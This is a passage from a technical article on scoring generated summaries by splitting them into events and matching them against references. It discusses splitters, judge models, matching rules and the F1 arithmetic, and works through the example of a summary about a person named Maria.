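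Even a fact without pronouns may be impossible to judge alone. In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026) look for unclear references ("this method"), comparisons with one side missing ("better" than what?) and missing conditions, such as a date or an "if" clause. Rewriting a fact so that it can stand alone is called *decontextualisation*.

### The case for molecular facts

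Decontextualisation can go too far, since each added detail is another possible error. In 2024, Gunjal and Durrett proposed a compromise called the *molecular fact*, which is larger than an atomic fact. According to Liu and colleagues, the approach prioritises making clear which person or thing a fact is about and keeping the fact minimal.

Suppose Maria Lopez has a cousin who is also called Maria, and both appear in the messages. "Maria moved to Leeds" could then match an event about the wrong Maria. Adding the surname, as in "Maria Lopez moved to Leeds", solves the problem. "Maria Lopez, who lost her job on 10 April, moved to Leeds" also solves it, but the summary could then lose credit for the move because of a mistake about the date.

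Liu and colleagues found evidence of this risk when they split 200 long answers into facts with several systems and had a language model check the facts. VeriScore, which keeps modifiers such as times and places inside each fact, produced the highest share of facts that could stand alone, 98.0%. But the original text supported only 97.0% of VeriScore's facts, compared with 98.5% for the team's own system. When the team read some of the output, they found that VeriScore sometimes added context that the text didn't contain.

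Molecular facts are difficult to produce because the amount of context they need depends on who else is in the text. The splitter may need to read months of messages to know whether "Maria" is ambiguous. For a conversation between two people with different names, replacing the pronouns with names will often be enough.

### How unit size changes the score

In the Maria example, R4 and G5 both combine a move with its reason. Suppose the splitter divides each into two units, one for the move and one for the reason. The reference now has six events, the summary has seven, and five match:

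precision = 5/7 ≈ 0.71

recall = 5/6 ≈ 0.83

F1 = 10/13 ≈ 0.77

Before the split, F1 was 8/11, or 0.73. Neither text has changed.

When events match one to one, it is possible to predict whether splitting an event will raise or lower F1. If m is the number of matches, g the number of generated events and r the number of reference events, then F1 = 2m ÷ (g + r). Splitting a matched pair in two adds 2 to both the top and the bottom, which raises F1 unless it is already 1. Splitting an unmatched event adds 1 to the bottom only, which lowers F1 unless it is already 0. If the splitter had divided the invented baking prize into "she entered a contest" and "she won it", F1 would have fallen to 8/12, or 0.67. Finer splitting therefore favours summaries with detailed correct events over those with detailed errors.

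It also gives partial credit. Suppose G5 had the right move but the wrong reason. With the events left whole, a strict judge would reject the pair (F1 = 6/11, or 0.55) and a lenient one would accept it (8/11, or 0.73). With the events split, the move matches and the reason doesn't, so F1 is 8/13, or 0.62. (The split also separates the move from its cause, so the link between them may go unchecked.)

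The problem gets worse if the splitter treats the two texts differently. Suppose it divides G5 but leaves R4 whole. If the judge can match both halves to R4, precision is 5/7, recall is 4/5 and F1 is 0.75. If R4 can have only one match, half of G5 is left unmatched and F1 drops to 0.67. Tran and colleagues reject one-to-one matching because, when a system divides two reference statements into five correct facts, it leaves three unmatched and counts them as errors.

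### How much the splitter matters in practice

People and models often disagree about how finely to split a text. In *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), human annotators and ChatGPT split 277 sentences into claims, and their claim counts differed for 66 sentences. ChatGPT produced more claims than the annotators for 48 of these sentences and fewer for 18.

Wanner and colleagues measured what such differences do to FActScore. They took 500 biographies from each of 12 language models and scored the same texts with seven splitting methods. These are the averages for four of the methods:

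| Splitting method | Facts per biography | Facts that the original sentence supports | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with Russell-style examples | 43.5 | 96.0% | 33.0 |
| FActScore's own prompt | 32.6 | 97.2% | 35.3 |
| Prompt from WiCE, a fact-checking dataset | 20.2 | 98.1% | 33.0 |
| PredPatt, which follows grammar | 33.2 | 86.0% | 24.1 |

The same biographies score between 24.1 and 35.3 across the seven methods, and most of that range comes from PredPatt. It turned a mention of "civil rights" into "Rights are civil", and a sentence about John Nash's education into "The bachelor possessed a master's degree". Scores from the six methods that split text with a language model are within 2.3 points of each other. The Russell-style prompt produces more than twice as many facts as the WiCE prompt, and both give 33.0. Unit size matters less here than the Maria example might suggest,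 presumably because, over thousands of biographies, finer splitting increases the numbers of true and false facts by similar proportions.

Results for individual systems vary more with the choice of splitter. GPT-4's biographies scored 51.1 with the Russell-style prompt and 55.9 with FActScore's own prompt. GPT-4 ranked first of the 12 models with each of the six language-model splitters but third with PredPatt.

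Wanner and colleagues recommend removing any fact that the original sentence doesn't support. Removing these facts raised PredPatt's average only to 27.6, eight points below the next lowest method, so invented facts explain only part of the gap. A fact like "Rights are civil" can pass the filter and still fail the comparison with Wikipedia, which is unlikely to state it.

They also propose scoring the splitters themselves with DecompScore, the average number of facts per text that the original sentences support. The Russell-style prompt scores highest, at 42.3, compared with 20.0 for the WiCE prompt. But a splitter can raise its DecompScore by restating the same facts in different words, as Huang (2025) points out in *DecMetrics*.

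### DecMetrics

Huang replaces the single count with three scores, all of which rely on a model trained to recognise entailment:

completeness = probability that the facts, taken together, support the original text

correctness = facts that the original text supports ÷ all facts

semantic entropy = −Σ P(C) log P(C)

For the third score, the model groups facts that overlap in meaning. C is one group and P(C) is its share of the facts. If a splitter divides G5 into the move and the reason, each of the two groups has a share of ½, and the entropy is 0.69 with natural logarithms. The entropy is 0 if the splitter writes the move twice in different words or leaves the sentence whole, because there is only one group.

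To train the entailment model, Huang had Qwen3-32B repeatedly split the Wikipedia summaries of 180 people, events and other subjects until nothing was left to split. This produced 4,889 statements arranged in trees. Positive examples pair a statement with its own parts, and negative ones omit a part or take one from elsewhere. The trained model judged 99.1% of held-out examples correctly, compared with 94.3% for the best general-purpose entailment model. It scored only 72.0% on MultiNLI, a standard entailment test, so its accuracy may not carry over to text unlike its training data.

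Huang then compared splitters on 4,390 claims:

| Splitter | Completeness | Correctness | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 95.7% | 94.8% | 0.32 |
| Mistral-NeMo-12B | 80.1% | 80.1% | 0.44 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 24.4% | 10.8% | 2.62 |
| Huang's model (0.78 billion parameters) | 93.7% | 99.0% | 0.28 |

The worst splitter, Llama-3.2-3B, has by far the highest entropy, at 2.62. With natural logarithms, that corresponds to about 14 unrelated facts per claim, whereas the benchmark's own splits average 1.5. The model evidently listed many things that weren't in the claims, which is why none of the three scores is useful alone. Huang's small model does well, but part of its training rewarded high values of these same three scores, so the comparison favours it.

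### Whether splitting helps the judge

Evidence from fact-checking is mixed on whether splitting a text helps the judge. *Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024) investigates why splitting improved results in some studies and worsened them in others. According to Liu and colleagues' summary, the typical errors it lists include lost context, ambiguity, splitting too finely and changes of meaning. *MiniCheck* (2024) found that splitting made almost no difference for GPT-4 and gave mixed results for specialised checkers, at two to four times the cost.

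Later results are no more encouraging. Huang tested seven checkers with and without splitting. Splitting with GPT-4 improved three, made three worse and left one unchanged, while Huang's own splitter made all seven worse. Dividing a claim into rigid slots can do even more harm. In *The Warrant Gap*, Dey and Collomosse (2026) had models check the who, what, when, where, why and how of a claim separately. On FEVER, a set of short claims about facts in Wikipedia, this cut the accuracy of Gemma2-9B from 88.7% to 61.1%. Checking the evidence again with the full claim raised it to 78.7%. The roles of typed events are similar slots, so a scorer that compares them one at a time may have the same problem.

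*The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) offers a partial explanation. Splitting a claim improved accuracy only when each part came with its own evidence, and could lower accuracy when the checker received the same evidence for every part.

Unlike summary scoring, these experiments require the checker to give a single verdict on the whole claim, and in most of these tests the claim fails if any part fails. If a judge correctly accepts each true part 95% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, a true claim in four parts passes only 81% of the time. Event-level scoring counts the parts separately, so one mistaken rejection loses one fact rather than the whole claim. The results are therefore a weak argument against splitting summaries, but a good reason to test the judge on units of the size it will receive.

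### TriQua

Liu and colleagues try to keep the context for the judge while still counting small units. TriQua writes each fact as a base of subject, relation and object, and attaches details such as time or place as *qualifiers*. The judge sees the base and its qualifiers together and marks the words that are wrong. The base then counts as one unit and each qualifier as another:

TriQuaScore = supported units ÷ all units, after removing duplicates

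Their example is a short text which says that France is in Europe and that its population in 2026, without the overseas departments, was 64.5 million. VeriScore splits this into two facts, one per sentence. RefChecker, which writes every fact as a subject, relation and object, produces four. TriQua produces two facts containing four units in total. If only the year were wrong, VeriScore would score the text 1/2 and TriQua would score it 3/4. RefChecker could also give 3/4, but one of its facts is only that France has a population of 64.5 million, and a judge can't check that properly without knowing the year or the territory.

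Liu and colleagues tested the three systems on 157 of the ChatGPT biographies that human annotators had checked for FActScore. With Qwen3.5-397B as the model behind each system, these were the results:

| Scoring method | Correlation with human scores | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| TriQua | 0.893 | 0.082 |
| RefChecker | 0.892 | 0.085 |
| VeriScore | 0.878 | 0.090 |
| TriQua, counting each fact and its qualifiers as one unit | 0.882 | 0.092 |

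TriQua had the lowest average error with all five models that Liu and colleagues tried, but its lead over the next best system was always below 0.01. The last row is more informative because it uses the same facts as the first and changes only what counts as a unit. Its error is 0.010 higher, which is more than the gap between TriQua and either rival. However, the human scores are shares of atomic facts, so a method that counts small units starts with an advantage.

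The systems differ more on harder material. RefChecker extracted 5,198 facts from 200 long answers on subjects such as business and virology, while VeriScore extracted 10,686. The original text supported 92.9% of RefChecker's facts, a much lower share than for the other two systems. A strict subject-relation-object form probably suits abstract statements badly.

TriQua didn't remove the penalty for splitting short claims. On a collection of fact-checking datasets that supply the evidence, checking each claim whole gave an F1 of 86.2, compared with 85.9 for TriQua. With a smaller Qwen model, the gap was four points.

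### Splitting errors in medical text

Jung and colleagues score AI answers to health questions against the conclusions of Cochrane reviews, which are expert surveys of the medical evidence. A language model splits each sentence into facts and replaces vague references. A smaller model then fills in missing context, discards facts irrelevant to the question and removes duplicates. The researchers asked doctors to check the splitting.

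Two doctors first labelled the same 46 facts, taken from 20 sentences, to measure their agreement. They agreed 96% of the time on whether a fact was faithful to its sentence, but only 70% of the time on whether a set of facts covered the whole sentence. They then labelled more sentences separately, bringing the total to 469 facts from 200 sentences. They judged 96.4% of the facts faithful and 96.0% complete. The facts fully covered 98.0% of the sentences, and 90.5% of the sentences had no duplicate facts.

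Jung and colleagues describe two main kinds of failure. In the first, the splitter overstates certainty. For example, it turned a statement that some studies had noted reduced chemotherapy toxicity with melatonin into a general association in adults with breast cancer. A judge might reject the broader claim, which would lower the precision of the system that wrote the original sentence because of the splitter's error.

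In the second, the splitter leaves out the size of an effect. According to one sentence, a modestly higher risk of lymphoma couldn't be ruled out in children taking a type of arthritis drug (hazard ratio 2.64, confidence interval 0.93 to 7.51). The extracted fact included the possible risk but not the numbers. This can hide errors, because a summary with the wrong ratio would produce the same fact as one with the right ratio.

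Duplicates also appeared more often in AI-written sentences (13%) than in sentences from the Cochrane reviews (6%). Generated facts determine precision and reference facts determine recall, so this difference affects the two scores unequally.

*VetScore* (2026) did a similar check on answers about animal health and found problems in 11 of 120 splits. Most were minor, and five were slight changes of meaning. Correcting the faulty splits by hand changed their scores by 0.07 on average, or 0.006 when averaged over all 120. Errors at this rate hardly affect an average over many texts, but they can matter a good deal for a single summary.

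### What to hold fixed when comparing systems

As with FActScore, the splitter and judge have to stay the same, including the examples in the splitter's prompt. Wanner and colleagues got 32.6 and 32.9 facts per biography with two differently worded instructions and the same examples. Switching to Russell-style example splits gave 43.5.

It is best to split the reference once, have people correct the resulting list and use it for every system. If a model splits the reference again each time, the denominator of recall can change between runs. Later steps, such as replacing pronouns or removing duplicates, should apply to both texts, and the evaluator should report any exceptions. Jung and colleagues removed irrelevant facts from the generated conclusions but not from the Cochrane ones, reasoning that experts had written those to answer the question. This is reasonable, but it means that irrelevant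 facts don't lower a system's precision.

The judge also needs to suit the splitter, so replacing one can change how well the other works. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) found that some judge models perform best on units larger or smaller than those FActScore's prompt produces.

Two easy checks show how much a result depends on the splitter. One is to report the number of units per summary and repeat the scoring with a second splitter. A ranking is more credible if it holds under both splitters. The other is to score the reference as if a system had written it. When Jung and colleagues did this with the Cochrane conclusions, F1 was 0.95 instead of 1, so the scoring procedure itself lowered F1 by about 0.05.

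## Deciding whether two events match

Once the texts are split into events, the result of matching them depends on how strictly the judge compares two descriptions and on what it compares. For each event, the judge can look for a single matching event in the other text or check the event against the whole of that text.

### One-to-one matching

In one-to-one matching, no event can belong to more than one pair. Hu and Wang score summaries this way on QFESum, their collection of 104 queries about eight long news stories, including the BP oil spill and the Yemeni uprising. Each query asks about one aspect of a story, such as the spill's effect on wildlife, and its reference lists the relevant events, 21.5 on average. The procedure is:

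1. Split the generated summary and the reference into sentences, and treat each sentence as one event.
2. Take a generated event and have the judge compare it with the reference events one at a time.
3. If the judge finds a match, record the pair and make that reference event unavailable to later generated events.
4. Repeat for every generated event.
5. Calculate precision and recall, using the number of pairs as the number of matches.

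Hu and Wang use a language model as the judge. They give it a passage and a sentence, and prompt it to answer yes if the passage fully supports the sentence and no if the passage omits or contradicts anything in it. Earlier researchers wrote this prompt to check whether one text supports another, and Hu and Wang reuse it to decide whether two sentences describe the same event.

The result depends on which event is used as the passage, because one event can support another without the reverse being true, as with entailment. If the reference event is the passage, a vague generated event can pass. If the roles are swapped, a vague generated event fails, but one with extra details can pass even if those details are wrong. Hu and Wang don't state which arrangement they used.

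### Two-way entailment

AutoDQ, the method that Wang and colleagues built for scoring video descriptions, doesn't pair events at all. It works as follows:

1. A language model extracts up to ten events from each of the two descriptions. Every event must be an action or movement, take no more than about ten words, and be impossible to split further. The model replaces pronouns with nouns and leaves out repeated events.
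2. The judge receives the whole generated description and the list of reference events. It labels each event as entailment, neutral or contradiction, and gives a reason. Recall is the share of reference events with the label entailment.
3. The judge then receives the whole reference description and the list of generated events, and labels them in the same way. Precision is the share of generated events with the label entailment.

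Wang and colleagues used a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo for both the extraction and the judging.

Because the judge reads the full description, a generated event can pass even if the splitter left the corresponding event out of the reference list. This makes precision less sensitive to splitting errors. The limit of ten events suits short clips, which average 6.3 events in Wang and colleagues' benchmark, but anyone using the method on a long conversation would have to raise the limit.

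Neutral and contradiction labels lower the score equally, but the distinction is useful to someone reading the results. In Maria's case, the reference doesn't mention baking, so the prize (G4) would be neutral. A statement that she moved to York, rather than Leeds, in June would be a contradiction.

Two-way entailment also takes far fewer calls to the judge than comparing events in pairs. AutoDQ needs two calls for each description, one in each direction. Pairwise comparison can take up to about 1,000 calls for one of the longer QFESum summaries, with 47 events against the reference's 21 or 22.

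### Duplicates, merged events and partial matches

The two procedures give Maria's original summary the same F1, but they diverge when the summary repeats an event, merges two or describes one less fully:

| Change to Maria's summary | F1, one-to-one | F1, two-way entailment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| It mentions the dog's adoption a second time | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| It gives the adoption and the pottery course as one event | 0.60 | 0.69 |
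| It says "she lost her job in April" instead of G2 | 0.55 or 0.73 | 0.63 |

**Duplicates.** Suppose the summary gains a seventh event, "she got a dog in March", which repeats G1. In one-to-one matching, R1 is already matched, so the new event counts as an error and precision falls to 4/7. In two-way entailment, the reference supports the new event too, so precision rises to 5/7. A model could raise its score this way by restating its safest claims. To prevent this, AutoDQ relies mainly on the splitter, which is instructed to leave out repeated events.

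**Merged events.** Suppose the splitter writes G1 and G3 as one event, "she took in a dog in March and started a pottery course in May". One-to-one matching can pair it with R1 or R3 but not both, which leaves three pairs, so precision and recall are both 3/5. A judge that requires full support might reject even that pair, because R1 contains nothing about pottery, and F1 would then fall to 0.40. With two-way entailment, the summary still supports both R1 and R3, so recall stays at 4/5. Precision is 3/5 because the reference supports three of the summary's five events.

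Checking in both directions doesn't remove every penalty for merging. In *ElectroChemLLM*, Mohanty, Nandigama and colleagues (2026) extract measurements from chemistry papers and check them against human records in separate precision and recall passes, because they consider one-to-one alignment brittle. In their tests, GPT-4o repeatedly combined measurements taken under several conditions into one record, which limited both its precision and its recall, however well it had read the paper. Merging "she visited Leeds in May and again in June" into "she visited Leeds" would have a similar effect, because it drops the months that distinguish the two visits.

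**Partial matches.** With a yes-or-no judge, one-to-one matching gives a pair full credit or none. Two-way entailment can give partial credit, because entailment may hold in only one direction. Suppose G2 read "she lost her job in April". The reference entails this, so G2 counts towards precision. The summary doesn't entail R2, which gives the date as 10 April, so R2 doesn't count towards recall. Precision is then 4/6, recall is 3/5 and F1 is 12/19, or 0.63. One-to-one matching would give an F1 of 0.73 if the judge accepted the pair and 0.55 if it didn't.

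The actual G2, "she was made redundant in April", fails in both directions if the judge is strict, because it omits the exact day and redundancy is only one way of losing a job. Rejecting this one match lowers precision from 4/6 to 3/6, recall from 4/5 to 3/5, and F1 from 8/11 (0.73) to 6/11 (0.55), although most readers would say that both sentences describe the same event.

A third option is to give each pair a similarity between 0 and 1 and add up these values instead of counting matches. *A Unified View of Evaluation Metrics for Structured Prediction* (Chen, Gantt and colleagues, 2023) describes an early example from MUC-4, a 1992 evaluation of programs that extracted facts about terrorist attacks from text. For some categories, an answer earned half a point if it was a more specific type of the correct answer. Redundancy is a more specific type of job loss, so G2 would earn 0.5 under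 this rule if we ignore the missing day. Maria's summary would then have 3.5 matches and an F1 of 7/11, or 0.64.

Graded credit avoids the sharp drop in scores between a lenient judge and a strict one, but someone has to decide how much credit to deduct for each kind of difference. Chen and colleagues suggest that requiring exact matches may be appropriate where precision matters most, and that partial credit makes more sense where some loss of precision is acceptable for better recall.

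### Greedy and optimal assignment

One-to-one matching has a further complication, because an event may have several possible partners. Chen and colleagues treat the problem as a graph. Each generated event is a point on one side, each reference event is a point on the other, and every line between them carries the similarity of that pair. The scorer chooses a set of lines that obeys the matching rule and has the largest total:

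match total = largest possible sum of similarities over the chosen pairs

precision = match total ÷ number of generated events

recall = match total ÷ number of reference events

With yes-or-no judgements, each similarity is 1 or 0, and the match total is the largest possible number of pairs. An *optimal* assignment finds this maximum. A *greedy* assignment pairs each event, in order, with the first acceptable partner and never changes a pair afterwards.

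The two can differ even with four events. Suppose Maria adopted two dogs, and the judge makes these decisions:

| | A: she adopted a dog in March | B: she adopted another dog in August |
|---|---|---|
| X: she adopted a dog | match | match |
| Y: she took in a dog in March | match | no match |

A greedy scorer starts with X and pairs it with A. Y could match only A, which is already taken, so the scorer finds one pair and F1 is 0.50. The optimal assignment pairs X with B and Y with A, for an F1 of 1. If the summary had mentioned Y before X, the greedy scorer would also have found both pairs. Its score therefore depends on the order of the sentences, even when the order doesn't affect the meaning.

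Pairing the most similar events first can still miss the matching with the highest total similarity. Suppose the similarities are 0.9 for X and A, 0.8 for X and B, 0.8 for Y and A, and 0.1 for Y and B. If a scorer starts with the highest similarity, it pairs X with A and must then pair Y with B, for a total of 1.0. Pairing X with B and Y with A gives the optimal total of 1.6.

Hu and Wang's loop is greedy if it accepts the first free match it finds. With yes-or-no judgements, a greedy scorer always finds at least half as many pairs as an optimal one, and the gap is usually much smaller because most events have only one plausible match. The difference matters more when events resemble one another, like the protests in a long uprising, or when the summary is vague, because a vaguely described event can take the only match available to a more precise one.

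The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method from the 1950s, finds the optimal assignment efficiently once the similarities are known. Getting those similarities takes more work, because the judge must compare every pair of events, whereas a greedy scorer can stop at the first match.

Chen and colleagues also describe looser rules, under which several generated events can match one reference event, one generated event can match several reference events, or both. They note that most metrics use the one-to-one rule because systems usually try to produce one output for each reference item. They recommend letting several outputs match the same reference item when that item is a group and the outputs are its members. A reference event such as "she adopted two dogs" needs this rule if the summary mentions each adoption separately.

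### How exact matching misses paraphrase

Whatever the pairing rule, the scorer needs a test for whether two descriptions mean the same thing. The simplest test requires identical words. It is useless for free-text summaries because it would not match even "began a pottery course" with "started a pottery course". But it has long been the standard in event extraction, where a system usually gets credit for a typed event only if it marks exactly the same trigger words and arguments as the human annotators. Two studies of event extraction measured how many correct answers this test rejects.

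In one news report from *BEMEAE* (Fane, Uddin and colleagues, 2025), the annotators marked "the vehicles" as the target of an airstrike. Seven of the nine systems in the study got no credit because they answered "convoy", a word the report later uses for the same vehicles.

Fane and colleagues relaxed the test one step at a time. These are the F1 scores of three systems on RAMS, a set of news texts:

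| Test | PAIE | BART-Gen | EEQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same words in the same position | 52.7 | 46.0 | 43.4 |
| Same words anywhere in the text | 53.8 | 47.8 | 44.1 |
| Also ignores articles, punctuation and the possessive ending | 56.6 | 50.9 | 45.3 |
| Also lets the scorer split or join lists | 56.6 | 53.1 | 45.3 |
| Also accepts harmless modifiers | 58.1 | 54.5 | 46.0 |
| Also includes answers that people judged correct | 62.9 | 61.0 | 49.5 |

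BART-Gen gains 15 points and moves from seventh to second place among the nine systems, while EEQA gains six and stays last. More than half of BART-Gen's gain comes from fixed rules that need no judgement of meaning. Those rules can't match an abbreviation, an alternative name ("Guccifer" for a Romanian hacker) or a more precise place (a concert venue in Orlando, where the reference had only "Orlando"), so the last step needs people or a model to judge these cases.

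The list rule covers cases where the annotators marked a list such as "weapons and explosives" as one argument, whereas a system might return "weapons" and "explosives" separately. On GENEVA, a second dataset, this rule alone raised the F1 of three systems by 6.4 to 6.7 points and didn't affect the other six. Without the rule, a system's rank would depend partly on whether it splits lists into separate arguments.

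*Beyond Exact Match* (Lu, Mao and colleagues, 2024) found even larger effects for general-purpose language models, which word their answers more freely than systems trained on the annotators' conventions. Its method, RAEE, gives a judge model the original text, the annotations and the system's answers. The judge decides which answers are correct and, separately, which annotations the system found. The next table shows F1 scores. PAIE and Tagprime-C are two of the best specially trained systems.

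| Task and system | Exact matching | RAEE |
|---|---|---|
| Finding events, GPT-4o | 32.76 | 63.50 |
| Finding events, Tagprime-C | 78.26 | 89.91 |
| Finding arguments, GPT-4o | 15.89 | 77.89 |
| Finding arguments, PAIE | 67.76 | 87.91 |

GPT-4o's deficit on arguments shrinks from 52 points to 10. Lu and colleagues attribute the larger jump for arguments to their length. Arguments average 2.5 words, compared with 1.2 for event triggers, so a system has more chances to word them differently.

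Recognising paraphrase accounts for only part of the gain. People examined a sample of answers that only exact matching had rejected and found two most common explanations. Either the answer was right but the annotators hadn't marked it, or it contained the core words with a few harmless additions or omissions. RAEE can accept unmarked answers because its judge is given the source text. Its precision therefore falls somewhere between event precision and faithfulness, and it would probably accept a statement like G6, which is true but missing from the reference.

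An unmarked correct answer can raise precision but not recall. This fits the results for the five trained systems that Lu and colleagues tested on finding events, where average precision rose by 22 to 29 points and average recall by only 9 to 12. The recall gains are therefore a better guide to how much exact matching lowers scores because of wording alone. GPT-4o was also the judge in these comparisons, so it may have scored its own answers too favorably.

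### Embedding thresholds and model judges

Some similarity tests are less strict than requiring exact wording and need less computation than a model judge. One compares only the head nouns, so "the old vehicles" matches "vehicles". Another turns each text into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and accepts a pair if the two embeddings are similar enough.

Embedding similarity catches many paraphrases, but it measures relatedness rather than sameness. "June" and "July" tend to have similar embeddings because they appear in similar contexts. "Lost her job" and "found a job" are also closely related. A low threshold may wrongly accept such pairs, while a high one may reject real paraphrases such as "lost her job" and "was made redundant". The best threshold also varies with the embedding model and the length of the texts. Lu and colleagues used 0.5, whereas the Norwegian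 news metric described earlier uses 0.7 with BERTScore.

Lu and colleagues compared several tests with the decisions of three human annotators on 800 items. They left out items that exact matching had already accepted, so the sample consists of the harder cases. The table gives the percentage of decisions on which each test agreed with the annotators. "Precision" decisions are about whether a system's answer is correct, and "recall" decisions are about whether the system found a given annotation.

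| Test | Events, precision | Events, recall | Arguments, precision | Arguments, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact matching | 28.6 | 72.5 | 31.3 | 54.5 |
| Head noun | 31.9 | 75.7 | 41.0 | 64.4 |
| Embedding similarity | 50.7 | 84.8 | 63.8 | 75.8 |
| GPT-4o | 78.3 | 86.9 | 84.6 | 83.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77.5 | 86.9 | 79.7 | 93.5 |
| Other people | 89.1 | 96.9 | 93.6 | 97.0 |

Exact matching rejects every item in this sample, so its agreement with human judgments is the share of items that people also rejected. The first column implies that people accepted about 71% of the event answers that exact matching had marked wrong.

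Embedding similarity does nearly as well as GPT-4o on event recall but much worse on event precision. Lu and colleagues explain that an annotation in the recall test is correct by definition and usually a single word, so recall only requires finding a counterpart for it. In the precision test, the answer may be wrong but still closely related to the right one. For summaries, this suggests that a similarity threshold is most likely to fail on plausible false events, which are the ones precision is meant to detect.

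Fane and colleagues' results are less favourable to automatic tests. Their annotators labelled 500 rejected answers from RAMS as correct, partly correct or incorrect, and agreed with each other at a Cohen's kappa of 0.84. (Kappa is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement.) Four similarity measures, including BERTScore, reached only 0.02 to 0.20 against the human labels. GPT-4o's agreement with those labels depended on the wording of the prompt. Given the reference answer, it reached 0.43 with expert instructions but only 0.20 with more intuitive ones, the same as the best similarity measure.

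Even so, the best GPT-4o version ranked the nine systems almost exactly as people did. Kendall's tau, which measures agreement between two rankings and has a maximum of 1, was 0.94 on both datasets, compared with 0.44 on RAMS and 0.67 on GENEVA for exact matching. The automatic F1 scores were still too low, by 2.5 points for BART-Gen on RAMS. Most of the scoring in this comparison came from the shared fixed rules, which helps explain why the rankings were so close even though the judge had only moderate agreement with people on individual answers.

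### Two judges on the same summaries

In free-text summaries, the judge has no fixed rules to follow, and replacing it can change the scores a great deal. Hu and Wang scored the same summaries with DeepSeek-V3, their main judge, and the smaller Qwen3-32B. They also had three postgraduate annotators score two systems, SHC and FG-RAG, on the eight queries about Yemen. SHC, Hu and Wang's own system, extracts events from the articles, groups similar ones and selects a representative event from each group. FG-RAG builds a graph of the people, places and other things in the articles. Its summaries are longer, with an average of 47 events compared with 28 for SHC.

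| Judge and sample | SHC recall | FG-RAG recall | SHC F1 | FG-RAG F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, all 104 queries | 15.27 | 21.56 | 12.21 | 10.71 |
| Qwen3-32B, all 104 queries | 28.69 | 43.00 | 22.63 | 22.47 |
| DeepSeek-V3, Yemen | – | – | 11.82 | 9.66 |
| Qwen3-32B, Yemen | – | – | 31.42 | 23.33 |
| Human annotators, Yemen | 42.02 | 32.62 | 29.50 | 16.82 |

Over all the queries, SHC's F1 is 12.21 with DeepSeek as the judge and 22.63 with Qwen, although the summaries, references and prompt are identical. DeepSeek found roughly three matching events in a typical SHC summary, and Qwen found about six. Changing only the judge raised F1 by about ten points, which would normally look like a major advance.

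Qwen is not always the more lenient judge. On one of the two collections of Syrian news, DeepSeek gave GraphRAG an F1 of 20.58, the highest of the five systems, while Qwen gave it 12.78, the third highest. The two judges also differed on whether SHC or FG-RAG was better for two of the eight topics.

On Yemen, the annotators gave SHC 29.50, close to Qwen's 31.42 and far above DeepSeek's 11.82. They gave FG-RAG 16.82, about seven points above DeepSeek's score and six and a half below Qwen's, so the FG-RAG result doesn't support the conclusion that Qwen is the better judge. The annotators scored SHC 75% higher than FG-RAG, a larger difference than Qwen's 35% or DeepSeek's 22%.

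Hu and Wang conclude that language models can effectively approximate human judgement in this task. Their data support this for the order of the two systems, since both judges and the annotators put SHC ahead on Yemen, but not for the scores themselves. Two systems on eight queries are a small sample for either conclusion.

### Why vague events pass

FG-RAG has higher recall than SHC under both model judges, but the annotators scored it almost ten points lower. Part of its lead may come from length, because a summary with 47 events has more chances to match than one with 28. Hu and Wang also report that the model judges tend to accept broad events as matches for specific ones, and that FG-RAG often writes broad events. For example, "protests spread across the country" might match a reference event about a march in one city on one day. The annotators found that more than half of the content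 in FG-RAG's summaries was irrelevant, much of it background or introductory description.

However, the model judges' recall figures cover all eight topics, while the annotators' cover only Yemen. For Yemen alone, Hu and Wang report F1 but not recall from the model judges, so FG-RAG may have had lower recall than SHC there under those judges too. The reversal therefore suggests, but doesn't prove, that the model judges were wrong about recall on the other topics.

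The "fully supports" prompt could encourage this leniency. If the reference event is the passage, it fully supports a vague generated event, and the judge would be right to answer yes. The mistake would be to use that answer for recall, which measures whether the summary expresses the reference event with its details. Two-way entailment handles this case better, at least in principle. "She moved" would count towards precision because the reference entails it, but R4 would still count as missing because the summary doesn't mention Leeds, June or the job.

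One-to-one matching also limits how much vague events can inflate the score. Each vague event can match only one reference event, so a single sentence about protests can't count as recalling every march in the reference. However, a summary with many vague sentences can still get a match for each of them, and a greedy scorer may match them to reference events before it reaches the more precise events that should have matched.

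### Writing the matching rule down

Judges sometimes disagree because the prompt leaves questions open. Lu and colleagues added a short list of criteria for known points of dispute, such as how to treat two names for the same thing, and asked the judge to state which criterion it applied. GPT-4o's agreement with people rose by one to four percentage points in all four tests, and its results varied less between runs.

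Mohanty and colleagues' instructions for chemical measurements are more specific. Their judge accepts differences in format (1 versus 1.0), unambiguous alternative names for a chemical and equivalent ratios. It rejects speculative unit conversions and numbers that are close but not equivalent. A system gets no credit for a correct value attached to a different mixture of chemicals.

That last condition is also useful for events. If a conversation mentions that both Maria and her friend moved house, "the friend moved to Leeds" should not match R4, however similar the wording. The condition also prevents an error possible with two-way entailment, where a judge reading the whole reference might combine the right action with the wrong person.

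For a summary like Maria's, the instructions should specify at least how exact a date must be, whether a more specific description is acceptable, and whether the reason must match as well as the action. G2 is a match under a lenient rule but not under a strict one. Either rule can be reasonable, but the evaluator has to choose one before scoring and publish it with the results.

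## Turning matches into scores

Two evaluators can agree on every match and still report different scores, because they may combine results across summaries, weight events, or penalize omissions differently.

### The F1 shortcut

Let M be the number of matched pairs, G the number of generated events and R the number of reference events. With one-to-one matching, precision is M/G and recall is M/R, so:

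F1 = 2 × (M/G) × (M/R) ÷ (M/G + M/R)

Multiplying the top and bottom by GR/M leaves:

F1 = 2M ÷ (G + R)

F1 is the share of all events, in both lists together, that have a match. For Maria's summary, that is 8 of 11. If nothing matches, precision and recall are both 0 and their harmonic mean is 0 ÷ 0, which is undefined, but the shortcut gives 0.

The shortcut needs a single value of M, but two-way entailment produces one count for precision and another for recall. Suppose a reference has five events, and a summary describes one of them in ten small, correct events. Precision is 10/10, recall is 1/5 and F1 is 0.33. The shortcut would give an impossible 1.33 (20/15) with M = 10, and 0.13 (2/15) with M = 1. With two-way entailment, F1 therefore has to be calculated from the separate precision and recall figures.

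### How length trades precision for recall

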